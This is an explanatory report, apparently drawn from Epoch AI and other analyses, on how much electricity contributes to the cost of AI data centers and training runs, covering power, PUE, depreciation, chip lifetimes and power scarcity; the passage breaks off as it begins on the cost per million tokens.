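# Electricity's Share of AI Compute Costs and Whether Energy Efficiency Limits AI Progress

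## Power, energy and the terms of data center cost

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized computers for training and running AI models. The largest now have a power capacity of about one gigawatt (GW), or a billion watts. A site of that size draws as much electricity as around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Even so, electricity makes up only about 7% of the yearly cost of a large US data center in Epoch AI's 2026 cost model. Chips, servers and networking account for most of the rest.

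Yet AI companies go to unusual lengths to get electricity early. A new data center can wait years for a grid connection, so developers are planning their own power plants, mostly gas-fired. Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, bases that total on records from the research firm Cleanview. Only about 2 GW was operating in August, most of it at sites of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, according to The Star's *AI's hunger for power sparks US private gas plant boom* (2026). The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that a 1.4 GW OpenAI campus in Texas will operate off-grid, powered by more than five hundred gas engines. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) attributes the rush to the large financial rewards of switching a facility on quickly. But critics in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) warn that off-grid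 sites could prove slower, more expensive and less reliable than an expanded grid.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt (MW) Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI calculation). Meta's engineers call power supply the main bottleneck in AI development, ahead of the supply of chips. They treat a lower electricity bill as a secondary goal, however, because the building and its chips cost far more than the electricity. Each GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts, but the engineers calculated that the site as a whole would do the most work with each one limited to 80% of that. This makes each GPU somewhat slower, but the power it gives up runs additional GPUs that more than make up the difference. Meta therefore planned for extra chips to get more computing from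 the available power, even though chips cost more than electricity.

### Power, energy and compute

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour. NVIDIA's standard AI rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall that holds 72 GPUs. It draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data center. At 100 kW, the rack uses 100 kWh every hour, while an American household uses about 29 kWh in a day. Those 100 kWh cost $8.34 at the price in Epoch AI's cost model, which is 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of US industrial rates.

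The electricity bill depends mainly on the energy used, measured in kilowatt-hours. Substations, power lines and gas turbines limit the power available at any moment, measured in watts. A company can therefore have cheap energy but be unable to get enough power where it wants to build.

Compute means computing capacity, or the amount of calculation done. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) gives about half an exaFLOP/s, or 500 million billion operations a second, for a state-of-the-art rack that draws 120 kW. Dividing the operations per second by the power gives the rack's energy efficiency, about 4 trillion FLOP per joule, which can also be written as FLOP/s per watt. The figure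 is for low-precision arithmetic, which AI models tolerate well.

AI models use compute for training, in which a model learns patterns from data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers requests. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot reply around 10^14. One training run therefore uses as much compute as about a trillion replies, which a service giving a billion replies a day would need nearly three years to produce. This comparison leaves out much of the compute used for both development and inference. Final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute spending at each of the three developers for which Ostrovsky shows figures, and the rest went to experiments and abandoned models. AI agents that write software also read and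 produce far more text than a chatbot does. A 100-word message to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. A household would have to send more than 400 of these messages a day to increase its electricity use by 1%.

### Turning a purchase into a yearly cost

Capital costs cover lasting assets such as buildings and servers, while operating costs cover recurring expenses such as electricity, staff and repairs. According to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a 1 GW site may cost $35 billion to $60 billion to build and about $1 billion a year to operate. These figures cannot be added directly because the first is a one-time cost and the second is annual.

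Depreciation is the accountant's way of spreading a purchase over its useful life. A $1 million server that lasts five years loses $200,000 of its value each year, on the simplest method. That understates the real burden, because the $1 million could have earned a return elsewhere, or the company borrowed it and owes interest. The capital recovery factor covers both the wear and the cost of the money. For a cost of capital *r* and a life of *n* years it is

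*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

With *r* at 10% and *n* at five years, this comes to 0.26. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer, so $1 million of servers adds $240,000 to the yearly cost and $1 million of buildings adds $130,000. The total cost of ownership is the sum of the yearly capital and operating costs. Epoch AI estimates it at $8.5 billion a year for a 1 GW site.

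The yearly cost depends heavily on how long the chips last, which nobody yet knows well. In the same model, it would be about $13 billion if the computing equipment were useful for only three years, and about $7 billion if it were useful for seven. The site would use the same amount of electricity in both cases, so electricity's share of the total would be higher with the longer life.

### IT power, PUE and utilization

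Companies and analysts often give a data center's size as its IT power, which is the power its servers, storage and networking can draw, excluding cooling and electrical losses. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total facility power divided by IT power. A site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 needs 120 MW in total.

PUE varies with the weather and the season because cooling equipment works hardest on hot days. At Meta's site, short summer peaks exceeded the level planners had allowed for. Epoch AI's cost model therefore uses a yearly average of 1.14 to calculate how much energy a site buys. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) instead uses a peak PUE to calculate the maximum power a site must be able to draw, about 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators.

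In these accounts, utilization means average power draw as a share of capacity. Epoch AI's cost model assumes 71%. At that rate, a hyperscaler's site with 100 MW of IT power would draw an average of 71 MW for its computers, or about 81 MW with cooling and losses. The site's energy bill would depend on that 81 MW average, but its grid connection would need to be able to supply 120 MW.

Part of the gap comes from cautious ratings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a GPU server rated at 10.2 kW peaked at 8.4 kW during training. The gap also depends on the type of work. In cloud measurements that the paper also cites, inference clusters left about 21% of their power capacity unused even at peak, while training clusters left only about 3%, because the GPUs in a training run work in step and hit their peaks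 together. An operator can therefore safely add more servers to the same power supply if they do inference, but has hardly any room to do so if they do training.

### Where the watts go

Less than half of the power supplied to an AI data center reaches the GPUs, according to a December 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. The estimate is for a site at peak operation and uses the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 systems. Including the rest of the server (ordinary processors, links between chips, storage) multiplies the power needed for the GPUs by 1.53. Switches between servers and other IT equipment multiply that total by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so every 100 watts for GPUs requires 244 watts from the supply.

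| Use | Watts per 100 W of GPU power | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 100 | 41% |
| Rest of the servers | 53 | 22% |
| Other IT equipment | 21 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 70 | 29% |

(The shares add to 101% because of rounding.)

Real sites differ, mostly in the last row. With a hyperscaler's peak PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.4, cooling and losses fall to about 17% and the GPUs' share rises to 48%. As a rough check, the 83,000 GPUs in Meta's data center, at 960 watts each, come to about 80 MW, or 53% of the site's 150 MW. That is between the 41% of facility power that Epoch AI attributes to GPUs and the 57% of IT power that the same factors imply.

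GPUs draw only part of a site's power, which also limits how much a better chip can save by itself. If a new GPU did the same work on half the power, and nothing else changed except that cooling and losses fell in proportion, the site's total draw would drop by about 29%. To halve the total, the processors, memory and network would also have to do the same work on half the power.

### The scale of AI power capacity

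By the end of 2025, the world's AI chips would have needed about 30 GW to run all at once. Epoch AI reached this figure by multiplying the number of chips sold since 2022 by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to account for servers, networking, cooling and other overhead. For comparison, peak demand is about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands, and Ardestani and colleagues at Meta note that the entire United States added 41 GW of generating capacity in 2024. Actual draw is lower than the 30 GW capacity because the chips seldom all run at their rated power. The estimate for the last quarter of 2025 also rests partly on extrapolation.

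The IT power of the largest AI data center has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, Epoch AI estimates. In August 2024 the largest was a Google campus in Papillion, Nebraska, with 237 MW. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, reached 626 MW in December 2025, and xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis took the lead in June 2026 with 946 MW. By November 2026 Epoch AI had New Carlisle in front again, at about 1,037 MW. These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so it is uncertain whether New Carlisle or Colossus 2 is larger.

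The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. Growth from 1,037 MW to 2,263 MW would mean doubling roughly every 17 months, much slower than the recent trend. It is too early to call this a slowdown, because the tracker excludes projects that have not started construction, and xAI built a 140 MW data center in 122 days.

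Computing capacity has grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year, compared with 2.3 times a year for power. These rates imply that each watt delivers about 40% more calculation every year, which agrees with the rate of improvement in hardware energy efficiency that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports. AI companies have used these steady efficiency gains to do more calculation while also buying more power.

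### Cost, construction and progress

People discussing AI and electricity often treat three separate questions as one: what share of AI's cost is electricity, whether a lack of power limits how fast companies can build data centers, and whether better energy efficiency would speed up AI progress.

Electricity's share of costs limits how much cheaper power could save. If power were free, a site like the one in Epoch AI's model would cost 7% less per year. The share does not measure how long the site would wait for a connection. Ostrovsky argues from the low share that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay whatever it takes to get power, so supply should follow demand. Ardestani and colleagues accept that the bill is small but still find power the tightest limit they face. Both positions can be right if spending more does bring more power, but only after years. Settling the question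 would require evidence on delivery times, idle chips, and how much one more megawatt is worth to a company that cannot get it (its shadow price, which can be far above the utility's rate).

Even a proven shortage of power would not settle how much efficiency is worth. Suppose new hardware does twice as much calculation per joule but costs the same per unit of computing capacity. If a company cannot get enough chips, the new hardware halves its electricity bill, which cuts its yearly costs by about 3.5%, but its compute stays the same. If the company has a fixed grid connection and can buy as many chips as it likes, the new hardware lets it double the compute on the site, although it must pay for twice as much hardware. The benefit also depends on how much the extra compute helps AI research, which needs good ideas and data as well. People often cite the human brain, which runs on roughly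 20 watts, as proof that computers could be far more efficient. How much AI companies would gain from matching the brain's efficiency depends on which shortage they face at the time.

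## What a one-gigawatt AI data center costs per year

Epoch AI's cost model represents a typical data center where an American hyperscaler owns the site, buys all its power from the grid and installs 1 GW of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 racks. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost at $38 billion and the operating cost at $0.9 billion a year. Spreading the $38 billion over the useful lives of the equipment and buildings brings the total cost, including operations, to $8.5 billion a year.

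The current model's estimate is $8.5 million per megawatt per year, down from $10.8 million in an earlier version for a 100 MW site with H100 servers (NVIDIA's previous generation). Using a larger site, newer servers and more recent prices lowered the estimate by about a fifth, so the figures below are approximate.

### The line items

| Item | Yearly cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 billion | 60% |
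| Networking between servers | about $0.7 billion | 8% |
| Building, substations and external cabling | about $1.8 billion | 21% |
| Electricity | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Maintenance, labor, land, tax and water | about $0.3 billion | 4% |

The servers' share and the totals for capital and operations come from Epoch AI, and the split between networking and the facility is calculated from them. Capital makes up $7.6 billion of the yearly total. Epoch AI counts 24% of the price of servers and networking as a yearly cost, but only 13% of the price of the facility. If *x* is the part of the $38 billion in capital spending that goes to servers and networking, in billions, then 0.24*x* + 0.13(38 − *x*) = 7.6, which makes *x* about 24. Epoch AI rounds both percentages, so the networking line could be off by several hundred million dollars, with an opposite error in the facility line.

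Epoch AI calculates the number of servers by dividing the site's IT power by the power each rack needs. The prices come from SemiAnalysis, and Epoch AI counts everything in the computing cluster except servers as networking. It bases the building cost on a construction cost index from the consultancy Turner & Townsend and adds 7–10% for liquid cooling. It sizes the substations, which step down the voltage of the incoming power, using a Virginia utility's rules and prices them using a Midwestern grid operator's guide. The cabling cost covers fiber that connects the site to outside networks.

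Another Epoch AI estimate puts the capital cost higher, at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for the rest, which matches the facility cost implied above. With $30 billion of hardware instead of $24 billion, the yearly total would be about $9.9 billion and electricity's share would fall to 6%.

The estimates for smaller operating costs rest on rougher evidence. Staff numbers come from a consultant's analysis and wages from the job site Glassdoor. Epoch AI estimates land area from the ratio of acres to megawatts at 18 large data centers. Because land does not wear out, Epoch AI counts its annual cost as only the return that the money spent on it could have earned elsewhere. The water cost is average use at AI data centers multiplied by the average commercial price.

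Tax is the most important of these lines. Epoch AI assumes no sales tax, since most states exempt data center equipment, and it estimates property tax discounts from incomplete public records. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) built their own financial model of a 100 MW site for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They estimate that losing typical state tax incentives would cut the site's life-cycle value by $338 million, about three-quarters of the loss if electricity prices doubled. An error in the tax assumptions could therefore matter nearly as much as a large error in the electricity price.

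### The electricity bill

The bill is the product of five numbers:

1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $591 million

IT power, average PUE and utilization give an average draw of 809 MW, so the site uses about 7.1 billion kWh a year. Dividing $0.59 billion by $8.5 billion gives 7%.

Electricity is by far the largest operating cost, at about two-thirds of the $0.9 billion. But operating costs are only about 11% of the yearly total, so electricity is about 7% of it. Electricity therefore matters more to an operator that already owns its chips and buildings, and so faces mostly operating costs, than to a company deciding whether to build, which has to consider the full $8.5 billion, most of it hardware.

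Two of the five inputs could be too low for some sites. If the computers ran at full power all year, the electricity bill would rise to $0.83 billion. If the site's PUE were also 1.4 all year, a figure Epoch AI uses elsewhere as a peak value, the bill would be about $1.0 billion and electricity's share would be 11%. That is close to the maximum at this electricity price, because PUE peaks only on the hottest days.

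Other estimates of the annual electricity bill are higher. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, puts it at $1.3 billion in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. A constant 1 GW load costs that much at 15 cents per kWh, so most of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from the electricity price. Rasgon still calls operating costs modest compared with capital costs. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports the same $1.3 billion from Foxconn, a large server manufacturer, for sites with the generation of chips after GB200. Foxconn expects hardware depreciation to be six times the power bill, or about $7.8 billion a year. Electricity would then be 14% of the combined cost of power and hardware depreciation, and a smaller share once buildings, staff and financing are included.

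The electricity bill also leaves out equipment that exists only because computers need power and produce heat, such as substations, backup systems and chillers. *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8* (2025) reports that, for inference, racks and supporting equipment cost most data centers more than electricity, even when the operator spreads the purchase over several years. In Epoch AI's model, adding all facility costs to the electricity bill gives about $2.4 billion, or 28% of the total. Much of that sum pays for walls, floors and fiber, so the full cost of supplying and removing energy is between 7% and 28%.

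### Dearer electricity

Electricity prices vary widely by location. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses grid prices of 5.5 cents per kWh in Houston and 18.5 cents in southeastern California. In Epoch AI's model, electricity would be about 5% of the total annual cost at the Houston price and about 14% at the Californian price. The total would be only 11% higher in California than in Houston.

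Electricity prices can also jump. Ostrovsky reports that wholesale electricity in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states cost 76% more in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If the site's entire electricity rate rose that much, its yearly cost would rise by about 5%. The real increase would be smaller because the rate also covers delivery.

Newkirk and colleagues also modeled data centers that make all their own power. They report a levelized cost, which is the lifetime cost of the power system divided by the energy it delivers, with later years discounted. In West Texas, power from solar panels and batteries came to 27 cents per kWh if the site ran entirely on direct current and 33 cents if it used conventional alternating current, which needs more conversion equipment. The table multiplies these prices by Epoch AI's 7.1 billion kWh.

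| Case | Price per kWh | Electricity bill | Yearly total | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's base case | 8.3¢ | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7% |
| Price doubles | 16.7¢ | $1.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 13% |
| Price triples | 25¢ | $1.8 billion | $9.7 billion | 18% |
| Solar and batteries, West Texas, direct current | 27¢ | $1.9 billion | $9.8 billion | 19% |
| Solar and batteries, West Texas, alternating current | 33¢ | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion | 23% |
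| Solar and batteries, foggy site in northern California | 61¢ | $4.3 billion | $12.2 billion | 35% |

Tripling the price of electricity adds 14% to the yearly cost, and the more expensive of the two West Texas systems adds 21%. Both increases are substantial, but a company that expects a good return on $38 billion of equipment could absorb them. At the foggy Californian site, the total rises by 44% because the solar plant has to be large enough to get through the longest run of dark days. Electricity is therefore a small cost only if the choice of site and power source is reasonable.

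Gas power is cheaper at this scale. Newkirk and colleagues found that electricity from small gas plants of 10–20 MW cost 25–30 cents per kWh, while the cost from large, efficient plants approached grid prices. A 1 GW campus that built large plants would therefore be nearer the top of the table than the middle.

The Carnegie model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues provides a separate check. In it, doubling electricity prices lowers the value of a 100 MW site by $441 million out of roughly $10 billion, or a little over 4%. A tenth of Epoch AI's electricity bill, paid for 12 years and discounted at 8% a year, comes to almost the same amount. The match is partly luck, because the Carnegie model also includes taxes and the site's value after year 12. For sites that run on gas turbines until they get a grid connection, doubling turbine prices costs $168 million, while doubling gas prices costs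 only $20 million.

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares hypothetical 100 MW sites in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. The total costs are similar, even though energy is cheaper in the United States.

### The cost of an H100 for an hour

In the March 2026 interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells cost models of GPU clusters, puts the cost of owning an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. That includes the chip's share of the server, network, building, staff and spare parts. Doubling the price of power would raise the cost to about $1.50, so power accounts for about 10 cents of the $1.40, or 7%, the same share as in Epoch AI's model of newer chips.

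Newkirk and colleagues use an average draw of 7.3 kW for a server with eight H100s, or 0.91 kW per chip. With Epoch AI's PUE and electricity price, each chip's electricity costs 8.7 cents an hour, which roughly confirms the 10 cents.

Most of the remaining cost can be checked too. According to SemiAnalysis, an H100 server costs a typical hyperscaler about $250,000 with storage and networking, or $31,250 per chip. An annual charge of 24% of that is 86 cents per chip-hour. The building adds around 22 cents, based on Epoch AI's facility cost. Electricity brings the total to about $1.17, which leaves 23 cents for staff, spare parts and other costs. The server price comes from Patel's own firm, so this calculation tests whether the figures are consistent but does not independently confirm them.

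Patel applies the same reasoning to on-site power. An efficient gas plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity, and Patel argues that data centers could pay up to $3,500 while adding only a few cents to the hourly cost of a GPU. An H100 needs about 1.2 kW, including cooling and losses. At Epoch AI's 13% yearly charge for facilities, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds 3 to 4 cents an hour per GPU. This estimate excludes the extra fuel that less efficient generators would burn.

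Companies that rent their compute also pay the owner's profit. Patel estimates the rent for a gigawatt at roughly $10 billion a year, and electricity at Epoch AI's prices would be about 6% of that.

### How chip lifetime changes the total

The capital recovery factor sets most of the yearly cost, so it is worth seeing where the formula comes from. Suppose a company borrows the price *P* of a server at interest rate *r* and repays it in *n* equal yearly payments of *A*. A payment made *t* years from now is worth *A* / (1 + *r*)^*t* today, and all the payments together must be worth *P*:

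*P* = *A*/(1 + *r*) + *A*/(1 + *r*)^2 + … + *A*/(1 + *r*)^*n* = *A* × (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*) / *r*

Dividing *A* by *P* gives that formula. For a $1 million server at 10% over five years, each annual payment is about $264,000. The interest portion falls from $100,000 in the first year to $24,000 in the last.

Different combinations of lifetime and interest rate can produce the same factor. Epoch AI's 0.24 for servers and networking fits either a five-year life at about 6.4% interest or a six-year life at about 11.5%. So a company with cheaper financing can replace its chips sooner for the same yearly cost.

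Shortening the life costs more than lengthening it saves. At 10%, the factor is 0.40 for three years, 0.26 for five and 0.21 for seven, so Epoch AI's total rises to about $13 billion with a three-year life but falls only to about $7 billion with a seven-year one. Electricity's share is about 4.5% with the three-year life and 8.4% with the seven-year one.

Hardware lifetime affects yearly cost more than the price of electricity does. Shortening it to three years adds about $4.5 billion a year, while tripling the electricity price adds $1.2 billion.

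### The dispute over how long chips keep their value

Large technology companies have begun depreciating their servers over longer periods. Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates*, which summarizes a December 2025 press report, says Alphabet and Microsoft use six years, up from three in 2020. Meta moved to 5.5 years in 2025, which lowered its depreciation expense by $2.3 billion over nine months. Amazon had moved to six years but returned to five for some equipment. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) notes that Amazon and Meta changed their estimates in opposite directions in the same year.

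Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accuses these companies of overstating their profits. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The argument rests on NVIDIA now releasing a new generation of chips every year, instead of every 18–24 months. One critic in an earlier Fortune (2025) article puts the true economic life of a GPU at one or two years.

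Patel disagrees but explains how such a fall in value would happen. NVIDIA triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50% to 100%, so the cost of a given amount of computing drops. If customers could buy as many new chips as they wanted, they wouldn't pay much more for an old one than the same work costs on a new one. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would then rent for $1 in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027. At those prices, an owner without a long contract would never earn back the full $1.40 an hour.

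But customers cannot buy as many new chips as they want. Patel argues that in a shortage, a chip's rent depends on what a customer can earn with it, and better AI models raise that amount. An H100 produces more text with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than with the older and larger GPT-4, and the text is worth more. Patel had seen AI labs sign contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour for another two or three years, above the $2 that the chips earned when they were newer. Newkirk and colleagues also use $2.40, from an index of H100 rental prices. Fortune reports that the investment research firm Alpine Macro also considers the fears about depreciation overstated.

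These prices are strong evidence against a useful life of one or two years, at least for the H100. They are weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, which will be five years old in 2031. If production catches up with demand before then, rents could fall as Burry's side expects.

Breakdowns could also end a chip's life early. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. It bases this on the Titan supercomputer, which ran from 2012 to 2019 and whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. That average may not apply to modern chips, because some of Titan's GPUs failed much earlier than expected, and replacements installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. But Patel says that technicians have to remove around 15% of newly installed Blackwell GPUs, the generation in the GB200, though some only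 need to be plugged back in.

An accounting schedule changes the profit a company reports in a given year, but not what it paid for its chips. Electricity's share of the cost depends on how long the chips actually do useful work. If Burry is right, that share is below 7%.

### When to retire an old chip

Switching off a chip does not recover its full purchase price, so the chip is worth running as long as its output earns more than the cost of keeping it on. For an H100, that cost is about 13 cents an hour, with 9 cents for electricity and, at Epoch AI's rates, 4 cents for maintenance, staff and other operating expenses. Even the pessimistic 2027 rent of 70 cents an hour is about five times as much. A chip that never earns back its price can therefore still be worth running for years.

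If rents kept falling by 30% a year after 2027, as in the pessimistic case, they would reach the running cost of 13 cents around 2032, roughly a decade after the first H100s. Doubling the electricity price would raise the running cost to about 21 cents, and rents would reach it more than a year earlier. Electricity makes up about two-thirds of the running cost, so its price matters much more when deciding whether to retire an old chip than when deciding whether to buy a new one.

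The rule changes if power is scarce, because an old chip then takes up power that a newer one could use, and the owner gives up what the newer chip would have earned. Ardestani and colleagues at Meta compared clusters of H100s and GB200s within the same power budget. Fewer GB200s fit, but each did 2.4 times the work of an H100, so the GB200 cluster did 1.9 times as much work in total.

Suppose a data center has no spare power and can buy GB200s. GB200 hardware that needs the same power as an H100 produces 1.9 times as much, so replacing an H100 adds 0.9 of an H100's output. At Epoch AI's prices, the new hardware costs about 70 cents an hour for each H100 it replaces, so the swap pays if an hour of H100 output is worth more than about 78 cents. If that hour is worth $2.40, the extra output is worth $2.16, about three times what the hardware costs. If it is worth only 70 cents, the extra output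 is worth 63 cents, which is less than the hardware costs, and the owner should keep the H100s.

High rents can therefore shorten a chip's life at a site that has run out of power, even though they make the chip more valuable. The calculation leaves out the work lost during the swap and the cost of refitting the building for liquid cooling, both of which favor keeping the old chips. It also leaves out the value of selling the H100s or moving them to a site with spare power, which favors replacing them. In *Rearchitecting Datacenter Lifecycle for AI*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name frequent upgrades as one reason AI data centers cost so much and propose managing hardware by its total cost of ownership.

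A company that has spare power but cannot get enough new chips would instead install any GB200s it received in an empty hall and keep its H100s running until they broke down or earned less than their 13 cents. A chip's useful life, and therefore electricity's share of the cost, depends partly on whether power or chips are harder to get.

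## Electricity's share of training and serving costs

A data center's yearly cost covers all the work its chips do, so only part of it should be assigned to any one AI model. A developer may train a model for only a few weeks or months and can then reuse the chips. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) therefore limits each training run's hardware cost to the value the hardware lost during the run. GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, but by this method the final training run cost about $40 million, including energy.

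### The cost of a final training run

The calculation starts with the price of one chip. Cottier and colleagues multiplied it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server, and by another 1.23 to include the network between servers. They then took off about 28% for each year of the hardware's age, to reflect the better value of newer GPUs. The hardware cost of the run is

value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.322

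Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The last number is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value when the run begins. It is higher than 28% because the loss slows as the chip gets cheaper, but the difference hardly matters for a run of a month or two.

For energy, Cottier and colleagues used much the same formula as Epoch AI's model of a whole site, and assumed that GPU servers draw 75% of their rated power. Later measurements support that assumption. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that a server with eight H100s averaged no more than 76% of its 10.2 kW rating, even during demanding training.

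At a recent price of $31,250, including its share of the server, storage and network, a new H100 loses about $1.15 of value per hour under this method. Its electricity costs about 9 cents an hour at Epoch AI's price, or 7% of the total. If the chip is already a year old when training starts, it loses only 83 cents an hour, and electricity's share rises to 9.5%. The method makes electricity's share look larger by leaving out the building, but it also writes off the chips faster than Epoch AI's yearly facility model does, which has the opposite effect.

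Cottier and colleagues applied the method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. On average, energy was 9% of the cost of the final training run, AI chips were 44%, the rest of the servers 29% and networking 17%. The split between chips and the rest of the servers is rough because it is based on only three comparisons of NVIDIA server and chip prices.

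The dollar amounts are uncertain by a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs. One of the few checks is Meta's training log for OPT-175B, a 2022 model, which gives $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million for the final run, compared with $0.7 million under the method used here. If the method generally underestimates hardware costs, it also overestimates electricity's share. Totals based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average, so electricity would have been closer to 4% or 5% of the cost for a developer that rented its chips at those prices.

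### Adding staff and experiments

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and staff, of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. They assumed development used between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run, with a median of 2.2. To estimate staff costs, they counted the contributors named for each model and estimated their pay and the share of their time spent on the project. The median pay estimate was $330,000 a year, including company shares.

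| Cost | Final run, average of frontier models | Full development, range for four models |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 90% | 47–64% |
| Energy | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research and development staff | not counted | 29–49% |

Energy's share is lower in the last column mainly because staff costs make the total larger. The experiments also used electricity, in roughly the same proportion to hardware. Without employee equity, energy would be 2–7% of development cost and hardware 61–76%.

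Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, at 49%. Google trained it on its own TPU chips, which cost the company an estimated $5,000 each, much less than it would have paid for comparable GPUs. Google also credited 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues suspect they overestimated how much some of Google's contributors worked on the model.

### Newer models

Those four models are now three to six years old, and developers publish less about training than they used to, so recent estimates are less detailed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used a simpler method. They divided a model's training compute by the speed a GPU achieves in practice to get GPU-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

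The same method gives a rough cost for a recent frontier model, which takes around 10^26 FLOP to train. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that Denain and Wu assume for most models. If it averages a quarter of that speed, training takes about 112 million GPU-hours. Renting the GPUs at $2.25 an hour costs about $250 million. Electricity accounts for about $10 million of that, or 4%, and for between 3% and 6% across the full range of rental prices. A developer that owned new H100s would pay about $140 million by Cottier and colleagues' method, including 7% for electricity.

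Denain and Wu examined how much of a company's research and development compute spending goes to final training runs. They had data for OpenAI in 2024 and for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
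| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, final training runs would be about 12% of MiniMax's spending, but that share is too low because the total still includes research on those models.

Counting only final runs therefore misses most of the cost of AI development. OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research and development compute as on its final runs, and even MiniMax spent more than four times as much. These ratios are above the range of 1.2 to 4 that Cottier and colleagues assumed, but the comparison is not exact because Denain and Wu counted everything a company spent on research compute, including basic research and unreleased models, whereas Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing one model.

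The extra experiments greatly increase the total electricity bill but affect electricity's share less, and in two opposite ways. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, between runs or after a failed job, so they use somewhat less electricity per dollar of hardware. But more spending on compute makes staff a smaller part of the total, which raises electricity's share. Suppose energy is 9% of compute costs, and staff are 40% of development cost when the project uses 2.2 times the compute of the final run. Energy is then about 5% of the total. If the project used ten times the compute with the same staff, energy would rise to about 8%. If staff costs grew as fast as compute, it would stay at about 5%.

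Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training. If electricity was 4–7% of the training cost, it came to between $160 million and $290 million, or 2–3% of the company's total spending. Electricity for serving its models would add to that.

### The cost of a million tokens

Companies usually price inference by the token, a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes. The cost of serving a million tokens depends on a GPU's hourly cost and how many tokens it processes per hour.

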